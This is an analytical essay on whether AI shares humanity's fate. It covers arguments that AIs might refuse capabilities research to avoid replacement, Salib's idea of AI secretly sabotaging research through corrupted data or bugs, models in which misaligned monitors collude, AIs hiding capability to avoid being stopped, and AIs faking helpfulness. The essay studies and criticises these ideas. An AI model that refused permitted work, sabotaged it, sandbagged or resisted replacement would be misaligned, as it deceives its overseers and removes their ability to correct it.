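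Salib expects the order in the top row, because AI should gain easier abilities first. Almost anyone who has seen a *Terminator* film can grasp the danger, only a few experts can improve the best AI, and no one has solved alignment. If the AI systems could decide, progress would then stall at roughly human level, and people would have a chance to solve alignment first. Salib adds that it would be good news if alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, since people would probably solve it soon too.

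That last step is weaker than it looks, because an AI may find it easier to align a successor with itself than people find it to align an AI with them. A reply to a later essay on the subject suggests how. An AI as good at research as the best humans could change itself in small steps, such as by choosing its own training material, and keep only the changes that left its values mostly intact. The best current training methods would also suit it, since they had produced it. If this is right, the AI isn't really in the same boat as humans, because it can become more capable in a way that is fairly safe for itself but very dangerous for everyone else.

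Manheim (2025) wrote *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* largely for future AI systems to read. He argues that when a company's models do AI research, they are building their replacements rather than improving themselves, and that the company will probably discard them once the replacements are ready. He thinks even an AI that cared nothing for people should worry about an AI race that nobody controls, since it could end almost as badly for AI systems as for humans.

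But humans understand the danger too, and many are building more capable AI anyway. As another reply to Manheim points out, an AI might conclude that if it refuses, some other company's AI will go ahead. Companies also have good reason to keep the models that do the work and retrain those that don't. Training would then favour systems that believe their successors will be safe, whether or not this is true.

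Salib replies to this kind of objection that AI systems might cooperate better than people do, because they might show one another their code or predict what an exact copy of themselves would do, and because there may be only a handful of them at first. Manheim seems right to be less confident. As Salib acknowledges, revealing a neural network's code doesn't reveal its plans unless somebody can interpret the code. Exact copies are easier to predict, but rival companies' AI systems won't be copies of each other.

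Several people who replied to Manheim had taken part in role-playing exercises about advanced AI. In one, the players representing misaligned AI systems refused to build superintelligence because they didn't think they could control it. This shows how naturally the argument occurs to people, but not whether it would occur to an AI or change its behaviour. In another exercise, the American AI was willing to sabotage China's progress but refused to do more research for its own side until people it trusted were in charge.

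Salib's account also includes sabotage. He suggests that AI systems might stop humans from building something more powerful by corrupting their data, adding bugs to their code or producing false results that lead to dead ends. He presents this as a way AI might save humanity from itself, and perhaps it would. But the AI would also have deceived the people who relied on it, and would have done so because it shared their danger.

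### When countries share the boat

In politics, the idea of being in the same boat usually applies to countries. If somebody lost control of a superintelligence, it wouldn't matter much to the victims whether it came from the United States or China. Wong (2026) argues in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* that this gives the two leading AI powers a strong common interest despite their rivalry. He wants a joint committee of officials and outside experts to agree on danger signs, such as AI agents that seek power. He also wants the two countries to work together against dangerous AI built by criminals or extremists, and to allow more open exchange between their universities.

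Countries share the risks of advanced AI but not the gains. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, compare AI with nuclear weapons. A country that agrees to build fewer missiles can spend the money on hospitals, but one that gives up advanced AI loses new medicines, inventions and wealth, as well as any military advantage it hoped for.

Two countries could agree about the danger and race anyway. Suppose that each values winning the race at 100, losing it at 20, a tie or the present balance of power at 60, and a catastrophe at 0. In the middle column below, the chance of catastrophe is 20% if one country races and 30% if both do. In the right-hand column, the chances are 50% and 60%. The figures show what a country can expect on average.

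| | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It races and the other holds back | 80 | 50 |
| It holds back and the other races | 16 | 10 |
| Both race | 42 | 24 |

At the lower risk, a country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 42 when they could have had 60 if neither raced. At the higher risk, a country has no reason to race unless it expects the other to. Game theorists call this second case a stag hunt, and Salib suggests that AI development may be one. Countries can avoid racing more easily in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, but each still needs to be confident that the other won't race.

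With these values, a government does better by racing against a rival that holds back as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 40%. It could therefore believe that racing carried a one-in-three chance of destroying everyone and still choose to race. Shared evidence might change this if it showed both governments that the danger was higher than they had thought. That is probably the best argument for the committee Wong proposes, though the evidence might also show that the danger was lower.

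Goldstein and Salib also propose sharing the gains. A leading American lab would merge with a leading Chinese one, and the merged lab would get enough money, talent and computing power to remain the best in the world. Each country would get its own version of every model and about half of the computing power to run them. Neither could then use AI to dominate the other, and the lab could be careful because it wouldn't have a serious rival.

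The proposal is for a joint lab because a promise to share models would be hard to believe, since a country could hand over a weaker model and keep a better one secret. But a country could send good researchers to the joint lab and still run a secret one at home. Another drawback is that two superpowers using versions of the same model would share its mistakes.

The two governments' agreements so far are much more modest. They held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, they announced that they had established a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical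 except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

In mid-November, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. The two governments had planned another session of the dialogue for November, and it isn't clear whether the summit replaced it.

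Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the next day that the two leaders had also agreed that AI should never take major military action without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks mentions this. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed more narrowly that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing.

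Meanwhile, countries have continued to compete over the gains from AI. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that, in the week of the summit, the Trump administration moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced AI chips remotely. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" with Xi's view that AI shouldn't be a solo performance by one country. Each position fits its holder's interests, because a country that is behind has more to gain from sharing than one that is ahead.

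The incident channel is a sensible place to start because warning a rival about a dangerous AI agent protects both countries and needn't give away much of a lead, whereas slowing down or sharing models might.

### Why a shared fate doesn't make advice reliable

Sharing humanity's fate would at most make an AI less likely to be misaligned, but wouldn't make it more competent. An AI that would suffer from a ruined climate or a pandemic would have a motive to give good advice about it, but could still lack rainfall data or not know how a new virus spreads. Airline pilots share their passengers' fate more completely than any AI is likely to share humanity's, and they still make fatal mistakes. Airlines therefore test them in simulators and don't just rely on their wish to get home.

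Even on misalignment, being in the same boat helps less than one might expect, because those who share a problem can still disagree about what to aim for and who should do the work. Suppose the AI advising two countries on their shared aquifer runs in a data centre that uses the aquifer's water for cooling. The AI would then have as much reason as anybody to stop the aquifer from running dry, but it would also have reason to favour plans in which the farmers give up water and the data centre doesn't. It would be a biased adviser even if all its forecasts were accurate and its plan worked.

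Each version of the argument leaves room for advice like this.

| What the AI shares with people | What it would have reason to protect | Bad advice it could still give |
|---|---|---|
| The planet | A cool Earth | Block out sunlight, whatever that does to harvests |
| The power supply | Power stations and the people who run them | In a drought, supply the power stations before the farms |
| Trade | Its customers and its property | Sign a contract that suits the AI's best customer |
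| Danger from successors | Its own position | Reject a new model, even one that is safer |
| Danger to all countries | Everyone, from uncontrolled AI | Adopt a treaty that mainly slows its developer's rivals |

It is also doubtful that today's AI systems act on interests of this kind. By Salib's own reasoning, an AI has to understand that it is an agent with goals, and that something threatens them, before the threat can affect what it does. If a model answering a question about drought doesn't connect the drought with its electricity supply, its need for electricity won't make it more careful.

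A more capable system might make the connection and tell its users that humans and AI are in the same boat. This should hardly reassure them, because an AI that wanted people to stop checking its work might say the same thing as one that sincerely wanted to protect them.

Officials could check for some conflicts of interest much as they would for sycophancy, by rewording the question so that the data centre is in the other country, then asking again. If the AI gave whichever country had the data centre more extra water than the centre needs, they would know not to let it divide the rest of the water.

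## Does mutual dependence last as AI becomes more capable?

AI systems still need people, which gives people leverage over them. In two mathematical models from November 2026, this dependence can protect people for a while, but as AI gets better at managing without them, the protection can end well before the AI is fully independent.

### Partners that became unnecessary

Biologists call a relationship that benefits both partners a mutualism. One of the oldest is between complex cells and mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's energy. Mitochondria descend from bacteria that moved into larger cells more than a billion years ago. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) argues that this long partnership does not show that a weak partner can rely on a strong one indefinitely. Most of the mitochondria's genes have moved into the cell's nucleus,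 so mitochondria depend on the host to survive, and a host that stops needing them can lose them.

*Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in animals' guts, has no mitochondria. Other complex cells rely on mitochondria to help assemble the clusters of iron and sulphur in many of their proteins. *Monocercomonoides* instead uses a system known from bacteria, according to *Iron–sulfur clusters*. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* reports that two related species have also lost their mitochondria, and dates the loss to about 100 million years ago.

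Tractors and cars made working horses unnecessary much faster, and the United States lost most of its horses and mules. Americans still keep more than six million horses, mainly for riding and sport. These horses depend on people being fond of them, which is closer to alignment than to exchange.

These cases are weak evidence about how soon AI might stop needing people, because people design AI, whereas horses had no influence over the design of tractors.

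### When is exchange enough?

In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources, such as land, energy and materials. Four quantities matter most.

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Capability (κ) | How much of its own goal the AI achieves with each unit of resources |
| Independence (θ) | The fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without people, from 0 to 1 |
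| Alignment (α) | The weight the AI gives to human welfare rather than its own goal, from 0 to 1 |
| Needed share (x_h) | The share of resources people need to be as well off as before AI, when they had everything |

In the model, an AI counts as having a goal if it behaves as though it has one, whether or not it has an inner life.

Suppose that the AI gives human welfare no weight. If people cooperate and get a share *x* of the resources, the AI produces κ(1 − *x*). If it does without them, it keeps everything but produces only κθ. Cooperation is therefore worth its while only when

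κ(1 − x) > κθ, so x < 1 − θ.

An AI that could produce 60% of its output alone would give up at most 40% of the resources. People come out ahead only if they get more than x_h, so a deal that leaves both sides better off exists only when

θ < 1 − x_h.

If AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, people need a quarter of what they had before. Exchange can then keep them as well off as before only while the AI's independence is below 75%. At 90%, the AI would offer at most a tenth of the resources, which in the model leaves people with about half their old welfare. (This assumes that a quarter of the resources is also enough to keep people able to do the work the AI needs.)

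The condition does not depend on how capable the AI is. An extremely capable AI that still needed people for half of its output would have reason to pay them well, while a less capable one that needed them for a tenth would not. Mohseni therefore wants governments to track what share of AI's inputs, such as labour, chips and power, still requires people.

Comparative advantage means only that θ is below 1. Competition between AI systems for human workers would raise what people get, but never above 1 − θ.

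Even below the 75% limit, people may do badly. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, and people might already have lost a lot of land and energy to AI. If failure would leave them with half their old welfare, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power could offer them little more than half, and they would still be better off accepting. In Mohseni's illustrative path, the AI's independence and bargaining power rise together. The limit on that path is 67% independence, but exchange stops maintaining people's old welfare at about 34%.

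People's other kind of leverage is the harm they could do to the AI. If γ is the fraction of its full output that they could destroy, the condition for them to keep their old welfare becomes

x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

A fully independent AI would let people keep their quarter share only if they could destroy more than a quarter of its output. This gets harder as the AI's output grows, because damage worth 30 is 30% of an output of 100 but only 3% of an output of 1,000. Peace based on this threat is also less secure than peace based on trade, because the AI would be better off without people and so would have reason to look for a way to remove the threat.

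### How much alignment would have to replace it?

Once an AI doesn't need people and has nothing to fear from them, only alignment can keep them as well off as before. Leaving them their share costs the AI κx_h of its own output and produces human welfare of *b*, which is about 0.63 on the model's scale. The AI gains from this only when

αb > (1 − α)κx_h, so α > κx_h / (κx_h + b).

The table applies this to the case in which people need a quarter of the resources.

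| Capability | Alignment must be at least | If the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

These numbers depend on the units chosen. If the model scored human welfare from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, the 0.80 would become 0.04. Measuring an AI's alignment at 0.85 therefore would not show that it was safe. Whatever the units, the required alignment approaches 1, or perfect alignment, as capability grows without limit.

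### Could alignment survive competition?

An AI that leaves people a quarter of its resources has less to grow with than one that leaves them nothing. Mohseni considers a population of AI variants that spread in proportion to what they keep. Misaligned variants die out only if their expected losses from sanctions are greater than what aligned variants give to people. A sanction can be any loss, such as when a developer retires a variant or customers abandon it.

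Suppose monitors catch a misaligned variant 80% of the time and take half its resources each time. It loses 40% on average, more than the 25% that an aligned variant gives away, so it dies out. If the monitors caught it only 40% of the time, it would lose 20% on average and spread.

The monitors might themselves be AI systems from the same population. If misaligned monitors never report anything, then the more of them there are, the fewer variants get caught. This creates a tipping point at

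1 − 0.25 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 37.5%.

If 30% of the population is misaligned, monitors catch 56% of misaligned variants, which lose 28% on average and decline. If half is misaligned, monitors catch only 40%, and the misaligned variants take over. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they check. Developers can also choose which models to keep, but this helps only if they retire models that harm people, not just those that lose money.

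### Who has the leverage, and when?

An AI's dependence on humans may give only a few of them leverage over it. If the AI can buy the same thing from several groups of people, they will undercut one another until each group is no better off than it would be without a deal. The people with leverage are those who control something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips.

In one of Mohseni's examples, the 5% of people who control such an input stay better off than before, even without any alignment, until the AI is 92% independent. The other 95% need an alignment of 0.81 to stay better off when the AI is only 50% independent. This gap comes from his assumption, which seems plausible, that the majority have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. The situation resembles the worry about gradual disempowerment, with the owners of the chips in place of the ruler.

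People will get better terms if they secure commitments while they can still stop the AI's development, because a later deal would reflect its greater power. But a rule that stops any AI found to be very capable could backfire, because a capable AI that would rather not be stopped has reason to look less capable, whether or not it is aligned. If an AI loses little by hiding its ability and evaluators rarely notice, they can no longer tell from their tests which systems are dangerous. Catching an AI hiding its ability wouldn't show that it was misaligned. Mohseni advises against basing the decision to stop on capability alone.

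### Helping people as insurance

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask whether natural selection could make AI helpful even if no AI cared about people or planned to cooperate with them. They model lineages, each made up of copies of the same AI. In each cycle of training and deployment, a copy either uses some of its resources to help people or uses them all to make more copies. They define alignment as the share of copies that help.

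Making humanity better off doesn't by itself give an AI lineage an advantage, because its rivals also benefit from a healthier and richer humanity. This is the free-rider problem again. But copies that share software and data centres can all fail together. If people then restore the copies that helped them, helping makes a lineage more likely to survive such a failure.

Suppose helping uses 10% of a copy's resources and the chance of a shared failure is 2% per cycle. The table shows 50 cycles with one failure, after which people restore every copy that helped and no others. The last column compares each lineage's final size with that of a lineage that never helped and never failed.

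| Copies that help people | Growth lost in each normal cycle | Copies that survive the failure | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | None | 0% |
| 20% | 2% | 20% | 7.4% |
| 50% | 5% | 50% | 4.0% |
| All | 10% | All | 0.6% |

Selection favours the lineage in which 20% of copies help. The lineage that never helps grows fastest until the failure destroys it, while the one that always helps survives intact but gives up far more growth than it needs to for that protection.

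This works less well if people restore the wrong copies or the AI can repair itself. The share of helpful copies that selection favours is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1),

or zero if this is negative. Here *p* is the chance of a failure, *c* the cost of helping, and *h* the AI's ability to restore itself as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. People restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*. The next table keeps *p* at 2% and *c* at 10%.

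| Chance that people restore a helpful copy | AI's self-repair, relative to human repair | Share of copies that help |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 95% | 0% | 15% |
| 86% or less | 0% | About 0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 20% or more | About 0% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% |

Even if people could identify helpful copies perfectly, selection would stop favouring help once the AI could repair itself about a fifth as well as people could. At that point, it would still depend on people for most of its repairs.

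The ratio of self-repair to human repair can rise even if the AI does not improve. If the number of copies grows tenfold while the number of human engineers stays the same, each copy gets a tenth as much human help. Self-repair worth 3% of human repair is then worth 30%, which is past the limit. Selection can also favour lineages that put resources into repairing themselves instead of helping people. When self-repair gives more protection for the same resources, the switch is sudden and helping disappears altogether.

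People may also stop targeting their help, because finding out which AI systems deserve restoring takes effort and they can free ride on others who do it. Lo and Zhao treat careful targeting as an inherited human trait, which is a strange way to describe a decision that companies and governments make, but these institutions can free ride too.

In the most hopeful result, people reward helpful copies in normal times with enough extra data, hardware or money to offset what they lose by helping. Selection then favours lineages in which every copy helps, however well the copies can repair themselves. But the total reward would grow with the number of copies, so people would need to remain rich compared with the AI population.

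Punishment is less reliable. In one example, genuine help is the best strategy if each copy that evaluators judge unhelpful makes about 12% to 56% fewer new copies. With weaker penalties, AI loses more by helping than by being punished. Stronger penalties favour AI that only appears to help, because evaluators sometimes punish honest systems by mistake, and faking avoids that risk.

### Is enough alignment to survive competition enough for people?

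Selection may favour some alignment but too little for people to survive. Suppose each unhelpful copy reduces human population growth as much as each helpful copy increases it. As AI becomes very abundant, its net effect is harmful unless at least half of the copies help. In the example above, selection favours a helpful share of at most 20%. If the AI can also outgrow people without their help, the human population in the model eventually falls to zero, even though some copies still help.

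A fully dependent AI can't cause this. As the human population declines, people do less to repair the AI, so shared failures shrink the AI population and the harm it does, and people can recover. This protection is grim because people may go through repeated collapses.

When AI can partly repair itself, the result can depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point with different random failures. In 52% of them, alignment passed the level people needed within ten human generations. In one successful run, five early failures held back the AI population while the human population grew, but in a run with only one early failure, people died out.

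Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of assumptions. Selection favoured enough alignment for human survival in 2.4% of them, and the share rose to 36% when people also gave moderate rewards. These percentages depend on ranges chosen for illustration, so they aren't probabilities of survival.

### How the two models compare

| | Bargaining model | Evolutionary model |
|---|---|---|
| What decides how AI behaves | Each side's position if talks fail | Which lineages make the most copies |
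| Why an AI that doesn't care would help | It needs people, or they can harm it | People restore or reward copies that help |
| What ends this | Independence and bargaining power | Self-repair, or poor targeting by people |
| What could take its place | Alignment, protected by sanctions | Rewards that cover the cost of helping |
| Test of success | People are as well off as before AI | The human population doesn't die out |

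The models seem to disagree about whether incentives can substitute for alignment, partly because they use different terms. Lo and Zhao would call an AI aligned even if it helped people only because it got something in return, while Mohseni would call that relationship exchange. In either case, people need to have something valuable to offer the AI. Lo and Zhao also set a lower standard, human survival, which could be met even if people became much poorer than they were before AI.

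Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, is more hopeful and proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which humans and AI develop together. Neither of the other models rules out coexistence if institutions can keep rewarding helpful AI and restraining the rest.

### Objections and replies

Mohseni's claim that an independent AI would need almost perfect alignment applies only if its goals are insatiable, so that extra resources become more valuable to it as it grows more capable. An AI that wanted a fixed number of paper clips wouldn't have such goals. Mohseni credits Barnett with the objection that an AI with limited wants has little reason to harm people who can be satisfied with few resources. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) proposes legal freedoms that would give AI systems less reason to deceive people.

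Mohseni mostly concedes this. He solved his model for thousands of combinations of assumptions. Where the AI was largely independent, had most of the bargaining power and could do people serious harm, the median alignment required was 0.98 if the AI's goals were insatiable and 0.51 if they were not. He adds that people may also want the power to correct the AI. Even an AI with limited wants might resist correction unless it cared about people.

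Economic growth could also reduce the share of resources that people need. If capability rises from 10 to 100 but resources in human hands also become ten times as productive, people need only 2.5% of the resources, and the required alignment stays at 0.80. Mohseni accepts the arithmetic but doubts that human needs can keep shrinking, because people will always need some land, food and energy. He also points out that an AI with no concern for people has no reason to give them even 2.5%. This second objection is stronger, and it matches Yudkowsky's argument about sunlight.

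An AI that didn't need people might leave them alone. The forum essay *what would power seeking misaligned agi actually do* argues from examples in nature that powerful parties with conflicting goals usually end up cooperating, avoiding conflict or ignoring each other. Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing if the AI could get everything it wanted without touching what they have. But an AI could hurt people without hostility, by outbidding them for land and electricity. The examples in nature also involve parties that can hurt each other, and people might no longer be able to hurt an AI.

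The last objection is that institutions could constrain AI whatever its goals. The economist Robin Hanson argues that a law everyone accepts matters more than shared values, and that people could live on income from their property. Salib and Goldstein's proposal for AI rights also relies on law. Mohseni replies that somebody has to enforce the law after people have lost their leverage. If another AI enforces it, people depend on that AI's alignment. If AI obeys the law because it was designed to, that is itself a form of alignment. And if AI remains a tool, everyone else depends on the goodwill of the people who control it.

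He is right that this shifts the problem rather than solving it, but the new problem might be easier. It is probably simpler to check whether an AI respects a published property law than whether it cares about people.

### What nobody has measured

Nobody has tested either model on data. The thousands of cases and simulations explore the models' own equations, so they can show what follows from the assumptions but not whether the assumptions are true. Mohseni assumes that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable, but if new tasks for people kept appearing, exchange might last much longer. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they have no record of the kind of shared failures their model describes, which makes the value of the insurance very uncertain.

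Natural selection may also be too slow to matter. In some of Lo and Zhao's simulations, a population took 600 to 2,200 cycles to approach the alignment that selection favours. At two cycles a year, that would take 300 to 1,100 years, while developers can change how their models behave in weeks.

Independence would be the easiest of these quantities to start measuring. A government could ask the operators of a large data centre how long it would keep running if no person entered the site or delivered anything to it, and which unrepaired fault would stop it first. Asking every year would show whether the answer was moving from days towards years. The government would need to ask the same of chip factories and power stations, since a data centre that could repair itself would still depend on the people who make its parts and supply its power.
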